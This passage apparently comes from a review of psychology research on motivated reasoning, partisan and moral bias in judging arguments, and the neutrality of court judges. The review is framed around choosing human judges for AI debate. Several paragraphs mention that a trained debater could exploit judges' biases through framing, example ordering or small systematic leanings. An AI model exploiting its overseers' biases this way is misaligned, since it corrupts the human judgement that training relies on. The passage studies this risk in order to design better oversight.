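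This defence doesn't work against the larger studies that followed. In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), Persson, Andersson and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 3,000 people, after committing to an analysis plan. They found no general tendency for the partisan gap to grow with numeracy. Neither did the online experiment with 1,202 people, where more numerate participants did better on every kind of problem, by about the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. That experiment was a less faithful test because its problems were easier and the shortcuts often led to the right answer, so participants needed less skill to escape an unwelcome conclusion.

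Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to address Kahan's objections. They used the original numbers, recruited twice as many people as the original study, and checked with one of its authors that their panel was representative enough. Numeracy improved accuracy by the same amount, to within 0.2 of a percentage point, whether or not the right answer was congenial. On gun control, the original topic, the congeniality effect was larger among the less numerate half (19 points) than among the more numerate half (2 points), the reverse of the original pattern, although this difference was not statistically reliable.

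By their count, earlier attempts by other teams had produced one success (on climate change in Australia), six failures and three mixed results. The failures include a study by Lind and colleagues (2022) of how people judge the effects of taking in refugees, and the mixed results include the replication by Persson and colleagues. A later study, *Motivated reasoning about climate change* (2024), also found that more numerate people made smaller errors overall but were no more or less biased towards their own side.

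Most of these experiments use tables of numbers, and skill with numbers is only one kind of reasoning ability. Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres, in *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication* (2023), used a broader measure that combined the Cognitive Reflection Test with questions about openness to evidence and a test of whether people find random nonsense profound. They compared the scores with beliefs on 17 scientific topics that people consider politically divisive, from vaccines to nuclear power, in samples of 691 and 1,018 Americans.

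If able people use their ability to defend their party's position, higher scores should predict opposite beliefs in Democrats and Republicans. This happened on no topic in the first sample and on three in the second: global warming, evolution and the big bang. On global warming, higher-scoring Democrats were more likely to accept the scientific view (a correlation of 0.40) and higher-scoring Republicans were slightly less likely to (−0.16). In 40 of the 68 correlations between ability and belief across both parties and both samples, abler people were closer to the scientific view. They were further from it in six, and the other 22 showed no clear relationship.

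These figures concern beliefs that people already hold, which might reflect what they have read over many years more than how they would weigh a new argument. Pennycook and colleagues therefore ran two experiments in which they asked people to evaluate arguments about climate change in a partisan way. More able participants did not become more polarised, and may have become less so. In a British study, 504 people rated nearly 5,000 news messages in total, and more reflective people were, if anything, slightly less biased on political topics.

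The large studies therefore count against motivated numeracy as a general rule. Good reasoners are usually more accurate, so someone choosing judges for a debate has little reason to avoid them. But in the table experiments they were often just as partisan as everyone else, so choosing them would not remove the bias. These conclusions are less certain for debates conducted in words. Taber and Lodge, who used verbal arguments, found the most bias among the best-informed students, and it may be easier to think of an objection to an argument than to misread a percentage on purpose.

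### Prior belief or identity?

A congeniality effect shows that people treat evidence differently depending on whose side it favours. It is harder to establish whether they do so to protect an identity, because besides having different loyalties, Democrats and Republicans read different things, trust different sources and start with different beliefs about gun control.

In *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (2021), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand used this point to challenge the evidence for motivated numeracy. People who score well on reasoning tests may rely more on their prior beliefs about a subject, and researchers may have mistaken this for party loyalty. Kahan's experiment with the Cognitive Reflection Test is open to a similar objection. Someone who is confident, rightly or wrongly, that climate sceptics are closed-minded has a reason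 to doubt any test of open-mindedness on which sceptics do better, even without any wish to protect a group.

Yu and Opfer found some support for an explanation based on prior belief. Before showing 1,000 American adults the table problem, they asked what each person thought about the effect of gun control on crime or of a new skin cream on rashes. They found no motivated numeracy when they compared people by politics, but when they compared people by prior opinion, more numerate participants showed a larger advantage on congenial answers. The same thing happened with the skin cream, where no political identity was at stake. People had opinions about the cream too, with 57% leaning towards thinking it would make a rash worse and 38% leaning the other way.

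This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Yu and Opfer had not planned the analysis of prior opinions. On average, their participants did no better when the gun-control data matched their prior opinions (50% correct) than when it contradicted them (52%). With the skin cream, they did worse when the data matched their prior opinions (37%) than when it contradicted them (61%), which is difficult to explain by either loyalty or ordinary prior belief.

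Stagnaro and colleagues asked people about their politics and their prior beliefs on the topic before giving them the problem. People were 6 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer matched their prior belief. Controlling for prior belief reduced the effect of political identity only slightly, from 9.3 points to 8.1. Both seem to matter, although some of the remaining effect of identity may come from beliefs about immigration or policing that a short survey question can't capture.

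A cleaner approach is to give people a new identity. *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation* (2026) reports two experiments in which researchers randomly assigned identities to 1,411 American adults. Because assignment was random, the groups had no history of reading different newspapers, and the researchers found no difference in what they knew. Participants nevertheless had a lower threshold for accepting information that favoured their assigned identity than for accepting information that went against it. A favourable statement didn't have to seem as plausible before they accepted it as true.

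This is the best evidence so far that identity can bias judgement even when prior belief plays no part. It concerns whether people accept single statements, and a judge following a long exchange might behave differently. An experiment with new identities also cannot show how much of the disagreement between real Democrats and Republicans comes from loyalty. An assigned identity is probably weaker than one shared with family and friends, but real groups also differ in their knowledge, which could explain much of their disagreement.

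The choice between prior belief and political identity may also be too narrow. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, point out that people can want a conclusion for many reasons. Someone may resist news that coffee is unhealthy because they enjoy it, or because they see themselves as a coffee drinker. Researchers disagree about whether these two motives are really different, and about what to measure. A person's opinion on climate policy is a more direct guide to what they want to hear about it than their party is, since some conservatives strongly favour such policies. But a broader worldview may explain why the same person resists evidence on several apparently unrelated subjects.

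For AI debate, the distinction affects what a debater can learn to exploit. Better evidence might help if a judge resists a claim because of a specific mistaken belief, but wording may matter more if the resistance comes from a deeper outlook. Hutmacher and colleagues suggest that a conservative may find climate policy more appealing when it is presented as protecting God's creation than as a response to the limits of capitalist growth. A debater could use this kind of framing to argue for a good answer or a bad one.

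Hutmacher and his co-authors add that nobody can recognise a biased judgement without some idea of what an unbiased one would look like. Anyone can calculate the unbiased answer for the skin-cream table, but not for an argument about assisted dying.

### Opposed groups usually move in the same direction

Lord, Ross and Lepper's students said that reading mixed evidence had pushed them further apart. If that were typical, debates would do harm with any divided pool of judges, because a good argument against a judge's view would strengthen that view. But the students were reporting their own change of mind, which people may not do accurately. They had also all read evidence on both sides, so the experiment couldn't show the effect of either piece alone.

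Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock tested whether people move away from evidence they dislike in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, using three large survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. They randomly varied the evidence people received and compared the views of those who had seen it with those who had not. They found no sign of backlash. When the evidence had an effect, both supporters and opponents generally moved in the direction it suggested.

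This is compatible with a congeniality effect. Suppose an argument for a law should raise a judge's log-odds that the law is right by 1.0. A supporter who gives the argument full weight goes from 70% to 86% confidence. An opponent who gives it half that weight goes from 20% to 29%. Both have moved towards the argument's conclusion, even though the opponent weighed it unfairly, and the gap between them has grown from 50 to 57 points.

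A biased judge can still learn something from a debate. But if both judges vote for whichever side they think is more likely to be right, neither vote changes, and the debater who made the argument earns the same as if it had not made it.

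## Experiments on moral judgments and moral arguments

The skin-cream problem has a right answer, but people don't agree on one for abortion or the death penalty. A researcher who calls a judgment on either issue biased may only be expressing their own opinion.

Some psychologists have evaluated people's moral judgments by the standard of consequentialism, which holds that the right act is the one with the best results. Deontological theories hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when the results would be better. Bartels and Pizarro (2011) describe how many researchers came to treat deontological judgments as errors, much like mistakes about probability. When Bartels and Pizarro gave people dilemmas about killing one person to save several, those who chose the consequentialist answer more often also tended to score higher on measures of psychopathy and Machiavellianism.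 This doesn't refute consequentialism, but it suggests that choosing consequentialist answers to these dilemmas is a poor test of who would be a good moral judge.

### Testing for inconsistency

A matched-materials test, like the experiment that changed only the names on résumés, can detect bias without establishing which verdict is correct. Researchers randomly assign each person to read one of two versions of a case that differ in a single feature. Random assignment makes the two groups similar in their values and beliefs, so if their average verdicts differ by more than chance would explain, the feature caused the difference. If the participants also think the feature should not matter, some of them have judged wrongly by their own standards. However, the test misses any bias that affects both versions equally.

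Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009), in *The motivated use of moral principles*, first asked 238 students which facts about a victim should affect whether it is acceptable to harm that person for a greater good. For both race and nationality, 87% said it should not matter, and their answers didn't depend on their politics. Only 38% said the same about age, so an experiment that changed the victim's age would have proved little.

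The researchers then gave 88 students a version of the footbridge dilemma, in which someone throws a large man in front of a runaway trolley to save 100 people. Half read that Tyrone Payton was killed to save members of the New York Philharmonic, and half read that Chip Ellsworth III was killed to save members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The students rated how justified the sacrifice was and how much they agreed with general principles, such as never killing innocent people, even for a better result. Liberal students were less willing to accept the sacrifice and the reasoning behind it when the victim was Tyrone, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. More conservative students showed no reliable difference.

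That experiment varied both the victim and the people saved. In the next one, 176 people read about someone throwing a fatally injured man off an overcrowded lifeboat, and only the man's name varied between versions. The gap among liberals was smaller, at about 0.4 points. When the researchers asked some participants whether a victim of another race would have changed their answers, 92% said no.

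A liberal might defend the difference by saying that past injustice is a reason to be especially reluctant to sacrifice a Black man. Uhlmann and his colleagues tested this by giving 38 students both versions of the footbridge dilemma in sequence. Students who held that view should have rated the two sacrifices differently, but they rated them almost identically (a correlation of 0.98), and every student wrote that race should not count. Seeing both cases made the students consistent, but liberals carried the bias from the first case over to the second. Those who read about Tyrone first were relatively opposed to both sacrifices, and those who read about Chip first were more willing to accept both. In an AI debate, the side that picks the first example might gain an advantage in the same way.

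Conservatives showed a similar inconsistency about war. Early in the Iraq War, 144 students read about military leaders who ordered an attack knowing that it might kill civilians. Conservatives were about 0.7 points more willing to accept the deaths when American forces killed Iraqis than when Iraqi insurgents killed Americans. This is a weaker test because it changes the attackers as well as the victims, and someone could sincerely believe that an army may use force where an insurgency may not.

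In the last experiment, 92 students unscrambled sentences before judging the same attacks. Students given words such as "flag" and "loyal" were more accepting of Iraqi deaths than those given words such as "diversity" and "equal" (4.2 against 3.6). This result deserves little weight, because it only just reached statistical significance and other small experiments with subtle cues have failed badly when researchers repeated them. *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?* reports repeats of two studies of about 40 people each, which had suggested that feeling clean makes people less severe. The original effects were 0.60 and 0.85 standard deviations. In the repeats, with 208 and 126 people, both were almost exactly zero.

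The other experiments by Uhlmann and colleagues are also small, so the sizes of the gaps they found are uncertain. Still, liberals responded to the victim's name in three separate samples, and almost nobody was willing to defend doing so.

### When it is reasonable to reject an argument for its conclusion

Suppose a debater argues, from premises that a judge finds plausible, that a surgeon may kill one healthy patient to give his organs to five others. The judge replies that one of the premises must be false, though she can't say which. This would count against her in an experiment on belief bias, but many moral philosophers would say she is reasoning properly. They follow the philosopher John Rawls. In his account, people test their principles against their judgments about particular cases, and when the two conflict, they may revise either one. They continue until everything fits, a state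 Rawls called reflective equilibrium.

Probability theory supports part of this. An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false, so a coherent judge cannot be more confident that all the premises are true than that the conclusion is. If a valid argument has three independent premises and she thinks each is 90% likely, she should be about 73% confident in all three. If she also thinks the conclusion is only 5% likely, she has to change something. She can accept the conclusion, doubt the premises or do some of each, and logic alone doesn't tell her which. The surer she was that the conclusion was false, and the better her grounds, the more she should doubt the premises.

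But a slaveholder could have dismissed an argument for abolition in the same way. Reflective equilibrium protects firm convictions, including mistaken ones. Rawls tried to limit this by starting only from considered judgments, which exclude those that people make when they are upset or stand to gain from the answer. A judge who rejects a conclusion because she would lose friends by accepting it stands to gain from her answer, so she can't use Rawls's method to defend her verdict. But someone else reading the verdict couldn't tell that this was her reason.

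This objection undermines a common kind of evidence, that people rate arguments as weaker when they disagree with the conclusion. That alone doesn't show they are being unreasonable. Edwards and Smith's *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (1996) found that people examine arguments against their beliefs more critically and then judge them weaker, as Taber and Lodge also found later. Someone who had good reason to suspect a false premise would do the same. The objection has much less force against the experiments with Tyrone and Chip, because the students thought that race was irrelevant.

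### Moral verdicts and beliefs about facts

Reflective equilibrium also does not justify changing factual beliefs to fit moral ones. Even if executing murderers is unjust, that is no evidence about whether executions deter murder. Yet people who think executions are unjust tend to think they do not deter murder.

Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, proposed that people escape moral dilemmas by changing their beliefs about the consequences. Someone who thinks an act is wrong in itself but would do a lot of good faces a hard choice, which becomes easy if they decide the act wouldn't do much good anyway. Liu and Ditto asked people how wrong various acts were regardless of the consequences, and what consequences they expected. The acts came from trolley problems and from real controversies such as capital punishment. The more inherently wrong people thought an act was, the fewer good consequences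 and the more bad ones they expected from it. The link was stronger among people with stronger moral convictions and among those who thought they knew more about the issue.

The causation behind a correlation like this could also run the other way, since someone who comes to believe that executions don't deter murder may then start to see them as wrong in themselves. Liu and Ditto therefore had people read an essay arguing that capital punishment was inherently moral or inherently immoral. The essays didn't discuss its benefits or drawbacks, but they changed readers' beliefs about both.

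A larger, preregistered experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Motivated Political Reasoning*, Barron, Becker and Huck (2022) tested 1,500 people from a nationally representative American sample. Moral values influenced people's factual beliefs, and the effect depended on their existing political leanings. A financial incentive to distort beliefs had no such effect, so ordinary self-interest is unlikely to explain the result.

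This matters for debate because factual claims are the easiest for an opponent to check. In the debate on assisted dying, the two judges could in principle agree on how good the survey of bereaved families was and still disagree about the law. But Liu and Ditto's results suggest that a judge who thinks the law is wrong in itself will also tend to expect more abuse under it, and may be slow to accept a survey that found little.

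Some judges may not consider motivated reasoning a fault. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* reports three studies in which people treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for believing things the evidence alone didn't support, such as a friend's innocence. A judge who thinks this way could follow an instruction to be fair and still give the benefit of the doubt to the debater whose claim sounds more decent.

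### Do the reasons come after the verdict?

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) that people usually reach a moral verdict through a quick intuition, and then look for reasons to justify it to others. His best-known example is a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most people say that this was wrong. When they mention birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer reminds them that the siblings used contraception and were not harmed. Many run out of reasons but keep the verdict, a state that Haidt called moral dumbfounding.

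Uhlmann and colleagues present their results as experimental support for Haidt. The students they tested seemed to pick whichever general principle suited the verdict they already favoured, as if choosing from a "moral toolbox". If that is typical, a judge may pick a winner after reading the question and then use the transcript mainly to find reasons for that choice.

In Haidt's model, however, people seldom change their own minds by private reasoning but often change each other's, because another person's argument can prompt a new intuition. A debate gives judges many such prompts, and the most persuasive ones may be weak evidence. In the assisted-dying debate, the palliative-care doctor's story of one frightened patient might sway judges more than a careful point about the survey's design, whether or not that patient was typical.

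Critics have questioned both the example and the theory. Edward Royzman and his colleagues found in 2015 that many readers didn't believe the story's assurance that no harm would follow. These readers had a reason for their verdict, but the interviewer had ruled it out. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, accept that intuition drives much of moral judgment but deny that it drives all of it. They point out that people can give principled justifications for some judgments and change others when asked to reason consciously.

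How well people can explain their moral judgments seems to depend on the principle involved. Many can say that causing a death is worse than allowing one, but far fewer can state the distinction between killing someone as a means of saving others and killing them as a side effect, even when their own verdicts follow it. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007) collected verdicts on trolley problems over the internet and found a gap of this kind between people's judgments and their justifications. A verdict can still be sound when the judge can't explain it. The first judge in the assisted-dying debate, who nursed her father, may have learned something about suffering that she can't put into a general rule.

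### Good arguments, bad arguments and prior beliefs

In most of these experiments, people judged actions. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026), in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, asked people to judge arguments, as debate judges do. In three experiments, Americans rated how true they thought eight political claims were, then read one argument for or against each claim and rated how good it was. One claim was "Abortion should be legal", and others concerned climate change, gun control, private prisons and kneeling during the national anthem. Some were mainly factual, such as whether private prisons are well run.

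In the first two experiments, the good arguments offered strong evidence, such as a comparison of murder rates between countries. The bad ones restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. People rated the good arguments higher, but their ratings differed much more between arguments they agreed with and arguments they didn't. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that the effect of belief in the first experiment was roughly three times as large as the effect of quality. In the second experiment, half of the participants rated the arguments before stating their beliefs. This made no apparent difference, so being asked for an opinion first did not cause the effect.

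The third experiment had nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and compared two kinds of bad argument. One relied on a well-known person's endorsement. The other was inconsistent, with evidence against the conclusion in the middle of evidence for it. Participants rated good arguments highest, inconsistent ones second and endorsements lowest. For each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning inconsistent arguments contained almost the same sentences in a different order, followed by opposite conclusions. People on each side gave a higher rating to the version that ended with their own conclusion.

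Deans-Browne and Singmann saw this as confirmation that belief was driving the ratings, and they were probably right. But the ratings could still have been reasonable. An inconsistent argument about abortion might mention both a woman's bodily autonomy and the value of the unborn child's life. Someone who thinks autonomy matters more will conclude that the argument supports legal abortion on balance, while someone who disagrees will think it supports a ban.

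*Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) reports a closely related experiment with 152 Americans that allows a more exact comparison of the effects of belief and argument quality. Participants rated their belief on a seven-point scale, from −3 (extremely false) to +3 (extremely true), and argument quality on a six-point scale. Each extra point of belief added about 0.33 to an argument's rating, or 1.95 over the whole scale. Good arguments scored 0.79 above inconsistent ones and 1.45 above appeals to authority. The maximum effect of belief was therefore a third larger than the maximum effect of quality.

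Both figures are maximums. The first compares people at opposite extremes, and most pairs of judges are closer together than that. The second depends on how bad the researchers made the bad arguments. The same averages give a rough idea of what would happen in a debate where one debater makes a good argument for a claim and the other makes a weak argument against it. The table shows how much higher judges with different prior beliefs would rate the good argument.

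| Judge's prior belief in the claim | Lead over an appeal to authority | Lead over an inconsistent argument |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral (0) | 1.45 | 0.79 |
| Slightly against (−1) | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Clearly against (−2) | 0.15 | −0.51 |
| Extremely against (−3) | −0.50 | −1.16 |

The good argument beats an appeal to authority with every group of judges except the most hostile. It loses to an inconsistent argument with both the most hostile judges and those who are clearly opposed. These comparisons are rough because participants rated each argument by itself. In a real debate, an opponent could also point out the inconsistency, which might help the good argument.

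Belief raised the ratings of good and bad arguments by about the same amount. This fits the formula in which a debater's chance of winning depends on the sum of argument quality and congeniality, so a debater assigned an unpopular side can still gain by arguing better. *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2023) even found in one analysis that people with stronger beliefs were better at telling good arguments from bad, although another analysis of the data didn't show this.

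It is less clear why belief has this effect. Perhaps a congenial argument reminds people of other points in its favour, and they give the argument credit for those too. If so, they should sometimes misremember those points as part of what they read. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*, tested this by giving 112 people a surprise memory test. Belief again affected ratings more than quality did (1.2 points against 0.68), but it had almost no effect on memory, and the small effect they found was limited to inconsistent arguments. They also note that, in Bayesian models of argument, prior beliefs should affect how strong an argument seems.

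The pattern also appears outside American politics. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne et al., 2026) found that 840 British adults rated identical arguments about immigration differently depending on how they already felt about immigrants.

### Party loyalty among people who agree

Party members usually share their party's views, so an effect of belief could partly be an effect of party loyalty. Researchers can separate the two by studying people who take the same position on an issue but belong to different parties. *The partisan penalty* reports four studies with 4,406 participants, who rated the reasons other people had given for supporting or opposing a political statement. Participants gave lower ratings to reasons from members of the other party, even when they held the same position as those members.

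However, Democrats and Republicans may reach the same position for different reasons. One might oppose a war because of the civilians it would kill, and the other because of what it would cost. Someone who cares more about civilians would then prefer the first reason whoever gave it. The fourth study dealt with this by showing people the same reason with different party labels. When the researchers swapped the labels, the ratings reversed. People who felt more warmly towards the other party seemed to penalise it less.

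Prior belief about the issue can't explain that result, because neither the reason nor the position changed. A label can still be useful information when a reason depends on trusting the person who gives it, as with an unsourced statistic, but it is less relevant to a moral argument that readers can assess for themselves. The experiments with randomly assigned identities also suggest that loyalty affects judgment. *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* (Association for Psychological Science, 2026) explains that a sham personality test was enough to give people an identity as members of "Team Spain" or "Team Greece". But the claims they judged were about facts, such as which country has produced more Nobel Prize winners.

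Loyalty seems to matter less when researchers measure whether arguments change people's minds. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) tested 48 messages on 24 policy issues. Some partisans were told that their own leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view, but this did not make them less receptive to the arguments. The two findings are compatible, since a person can rate an opponent's reason lower and still be persuaded by it. But a debater's reward depends on the verdict, and a judgment of who argued better may resemble the ratings in *The partisan penalty* more than a measure of changed opinions.

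### Complaints about the same text

Clark, Kerry and colleagues (2025), in *Morally offensive scientific findings activate cognitive chicanery*, studied the objections people make to conclusions that offend them. In five experiments, they showed 7,040 American adults short summaries of research and varied which group came out better. One summary reported that liberals were less willing than conservatives to accept evidence against their politics, and the other version only swapped the words "liberals" and "conservatives".

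In the last experiment, participants read that either liberals or conservatives were more intolerant. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed with comments the researchers had written. The table shows how much more they agreed when they had read that their own side was more intolerant. The figures are estimates for people moderately far to the left or right.

| Comment | Liberals | Conservatives |
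|---|---|---|
| The writing is unclear | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Research can't settle this kind of question | 0.45 | 1.09 |
| The sample should be much larger | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Talking to a few people would be more informative | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| The researchers are unintelligent | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| The researchers use their high intelligence to manipulate people | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| This is old news | 0.33 | 0.30 |
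| This is preposterous | 0.68 | 1.78 |

Conservatives reacted more strongly here, but in the first experiment a similar swap had offended liberals more, so the results don't show that one side is generally worse.

Several of the complaints contradict each other, such as that a finding is preposterous and that it is old news, or that a study needs a larger sample and that a few conversations would be better. Clark and colleagues take this as a sign that offended people use any objection available. But each participant saw only one comment from each contradictory pair about a given study, so the experiment shows only that offence made both complaints more popular, not that the same person believed both at once.

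Clark and her co-authors acknowledge that prior beliefs could explain some of the complaints. Someone with good reason to think a finding is false may sensibly suspect the sample or the researchers. The complaint about unclear writing is harder to justify, because swapping two words doesn't make a text harder to follow. The swap had little or no effect on reported confusion in most comparisons in the first two experiments, but it had a clearer effect in later experiments that used summaries about political intolerance.

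These results call for caution in interpreting the reasons a judge writes down. Suppose the judge who opposes assisted dying writes that the debater for "yes" was hard to follow and relied on too small a survey. Both are proper grounds for a verdict, and he may sincerely believe them. If developers accept these reasons as the full explanation, they will train the debater to write more plainly and cite larger surveys. Neither change will help much if his real objection was to the conclusion, and the next judge may object that the speech was simplistic and had too many numbers.

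Clark and colleagues gave people a list of comments to agree or disagree with, so their experiments don't show what judges would write unprompted. Researchers could find out by writing two versions of a debate speech that differ only in which group comes out better, giving each to a different set of judges, and counting how often each set calls the speech unclear.

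## Studies of court judges, lawyers and philosophers

Most people in these experiments were students or members of the public with no special training in judging arguments. Developers could instead hire professionals to judge AI debates. Court judges already do nearly the same job, since they hear two opponents who both want to win and then choose between them. Moral philosophers spend their careers on questions like assisted dying. If professional training protects against bias, hiring them might solve much of the problem.

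### Two ambiguous laws

Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, ran a matched-materials test on 253 American court judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. The court judges all sat in state courts, about half in trial courts and half in appeals courts. Participants took the role of a court judge and ruled on two cases, each of which depended on how to read an ambiguous law. The researchers varied a detail that was irrelevant to the law's meaning but likely to stir people's loyalties.

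In one case, the law banned "depositing any form of garbage, refuse, junk, or other debris" in a wildlife preserve. The defendants had left 400 reusable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border. Half of the participants read that the defendants were aid workers who had left the water for people crossing the border illegally. The other half read that they were construction workers who meant to drink it themselves while building a border fence. In both versions, the question was whether reusable containers counted as junk or debris.

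In the other case, a police officer had warned a family-planning centre that a job applicant secretly belonged to a group on the other side of the abortion debate. In one version the centre gave out information about abortion services, and in the other it was a religious centre that counselled women on alternatives. The law made it a crime for officials to "knowingly violate" a ban on disclosing confidential information, and the officer said he hadn't known about the ban. Participants had to decide whether his ignorance was a defence.

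Participants then answered four questions that placed them on the two scales of cultural cognition theory. The questions came after the cases to avoid reminding participants of their loyalties beforehand.

Members of the public ruled much as the theory predicts. Among hierarchical individualists, 77% thought the aid workers had broken the law, but only 41% thought the construction workers had. Among egalitarian communitarians, the figures were 52% and 74%. The table gives the researchers' estimates, in percentage points with margins of error, of how much more likely people were to find a violation when that ruling suited their values than when it offended them.

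| Group | Water containers | Police officer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 29 (±9) | 16 (±9) | 22 (±6) |
| Law students | 8 (±20) | 15 (±18) | 12 (±14) |
| Lawyers | −1 (±22) | 5 (±19) | 2 (±14) |
| Court judges | −6 (±20) | −5 (±14) | −5 (±12) |

Court judges and lawyers showed no clear sign of bias and largely agreed on the answers. In both versions of each case, clear majorities ruled that the containers were not debris and that the officer had committed a crime. The public split almost evenly in three of the four versions.

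The results for law students are less clear. When the officer had helped the religious centre, 86% of egalitarian individualist students found a violation, compared with 63% of hierarchical communitarians. When he had helped the other centre, the figures were 65% and 78%. But the margin of error on the students' average bias is wide enough to include both no bias and as much bias as the public. Kahan and colleagues think the students were most likely about half as biased as the public.

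### The same professionals on climate change and marijuana

Participants also rated how dangerous various things were to society. On these questions, court judges and lawyers divided along the same cultural lines as everyone else. Hierarchical individualists worried less about global warming than egalitarian communitarians did, and hierarchical communitarians worried more about legalising marijuana than egalitarian individualists did. Kahan and colleagues concluded that legal training protects people from identity-protective cognition only when they are doing legal work. If so, a court judge judging an AI debate about marijuana would be no more neutral than anyone else.

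This comparison has a weakness, however, because only the legal cases were a matched-materials test. The risk ratings show that the professionals held opposing beliefs, but not that biased reasoning produced those beliefs. A fairer comparison would give court judges a study of marijuana's effects and reverse its result for half of them.

### Why legal training might help

Kahan and colleagues explain their results with an idea from the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn. He thought lawyers often agree about how cases will turn out, even though the written rules leave much open, because they have "situation sense", an ability to recognise what type of dispute a case is and which of its features matter. Howard Margolis, who studied how experts judge risk, described expertise in general in a similar way. Strong chess players recognise promising positions from experience, and doctors need to recognise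 a few plausible illnesses before they know which tests to order. An experienced lawyer would see the case of the water containers as a question about the meaning of "debris" and pay little attention to who had left them there.

Intelligence alone does not seem to prevent motivated reasoning. Court judges in one study averaged 1.23 out of 3 on the Cognitive Reflection Test, about twice the public's score. But large experiments using tables of data found that better reasoners were often just as partisan as other people.

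The sample of court judges was large enough to rule out a bias as strong as the public's, but not a small one. The data were 20 times more likely if court judges had no bias than if they had a bias of 10 points, but only 2.7 times more likely than if they had a bias of 5 points. A debater could learn to exploit a 5-point bias over thousands of verdicts, even if it might seem tolerable in a courtroom. The data also can't show whether court judges are less biased than lawyers, so it isn't clear that experience of judging adds anything to legal training.

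The police officer's case may also have been too easy for professionals. Lawyers are familiar with the question of whether ignorance of the law is a defence, and at least 82% of the lawyers in each group the researchers compared found a violation, so there was little disagreement for their values to explain. The case about the water containers is a better test, because between 25% and 40% of lawyers in the corresponding groups found a violation.

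Finally, the cases were imaginary, so the rulings could not send anyone to prison or draw criticism in a newspaper. The participants knew that the researchers were studying legal reasoning, and a court judge who noticed the mention of abortion may have taken extra care to look impartial. Lawyers may also have differed from the public before their training began, since the researchers did not assign people to law school.

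A larger body of experiments suggests that political bias in court judges is absent or small. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2017), in *Judicial Politics and Decisionmaking*, report 25 experiments with more than 2,200 court judges. The cases, again hypothetical, covered bankruptcy, criminal and civil law. Ideology had either no overall effect or one of about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would place the average member of one group at about the 60th percentile of the other.

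Court judges may also have biases that don't depend on their politics. In another experiment by the same three researchers, bankruptcy judges were more willing to cancel a student's credit-card debt if she had spent the money visiting her sick mother and buying her medicine than if she had spent it on a spring-break holiday. Conservative and liberal judges reacted alike. The researchers attributed the difference to sympathy, but Kahan and colleagues object that what the student bought was relevant to whether she had borrowed honestly. In *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017) reviewed experiments and field studies and found that several factors outside the law influence court judges.

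### Politics in real court decisions

Studies of real decisions have found more evidence of political influence. Researchers usually classify federal judges by the party of the president who appointed them, and rulings as liberal or conservative by who won. A union's victory over an employer, for example, counts as liberal. These studies tend to find that ideology explains a statistically significant part of the variation in rulings, and that other judges on the same panel can strengthen or weaken its effect.

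Kahan and colleagues think such studies exaggerate court judges' political bias. People rarely go to court when they know they will lose, so the cases that get there are unusually uncertain. Suppose court judges of every political outlook would agree on 9,999 of every 10,000 disputes. The parties would settle those, and researchers would see only the one on which court judges disagree. But this selection can also hide bias, because people may not sue if they know the courts lean against them.

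Their other objection is that applying the law sometimes requires value judgements. American law prohibits agreements in "restraint of trade", and someone has to decide what the prohibition is for. Justice William Douglas thought it should keep economic power dispersed, while Robert Bork, a law professor who became a court judge, thought it should benefit consumers. Each man's view matched his politics, but neither was ignoring the law. Kahan and colleagues would call it bias if a court judge ruled according to the litigants' religion or to help a candidate win an election.

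These are good reasons not to dismiss court judges as politicians, but they are less reassuring to someone planning AI debates on moral questions. Developers have little need for a debate when everyone already agrees, so the questions they put to judges will tend to resemble the one dispute in 10,000. On those questions, even unbiased judges may reach different verdicts because their values differ.

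A 1999 experiment by the psychologists Richard Redding and N. Dickon Reppucci comes closer to a moral debate. They showed court judges and law students research on whether the death penalty deters murder. According to Kahan and colleagues, the students' politics affected whether they would admit the research as evidence, but the court judges' politics did not. Politics affected both groups' views on whether the research should settle if the death penalty was constitutional. These results suggest that court judges agree more on technical questions than on the moral questions that the technical ones are meant to help answer. They don't prove motivated reasoning, since a person's values are relevant to whether a punishment is constitutional.

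### Do philosophers make steadier moral judges?

Philosophers have more practice than court judges with purely moral questions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether this practice makes their judgments more stable. They gave philosophers and two comparison groups the same moral cases in different orders. In one case, you can save five people from a runaway boxcar by switching it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, you can save the five only by pushing a man in front of it. People tend to condemn the push in either order. They often accept the switch if they read about it first, but tend to condemn it if they read about the push first. The order affected philosophers about as much as it affected the comparison groups.

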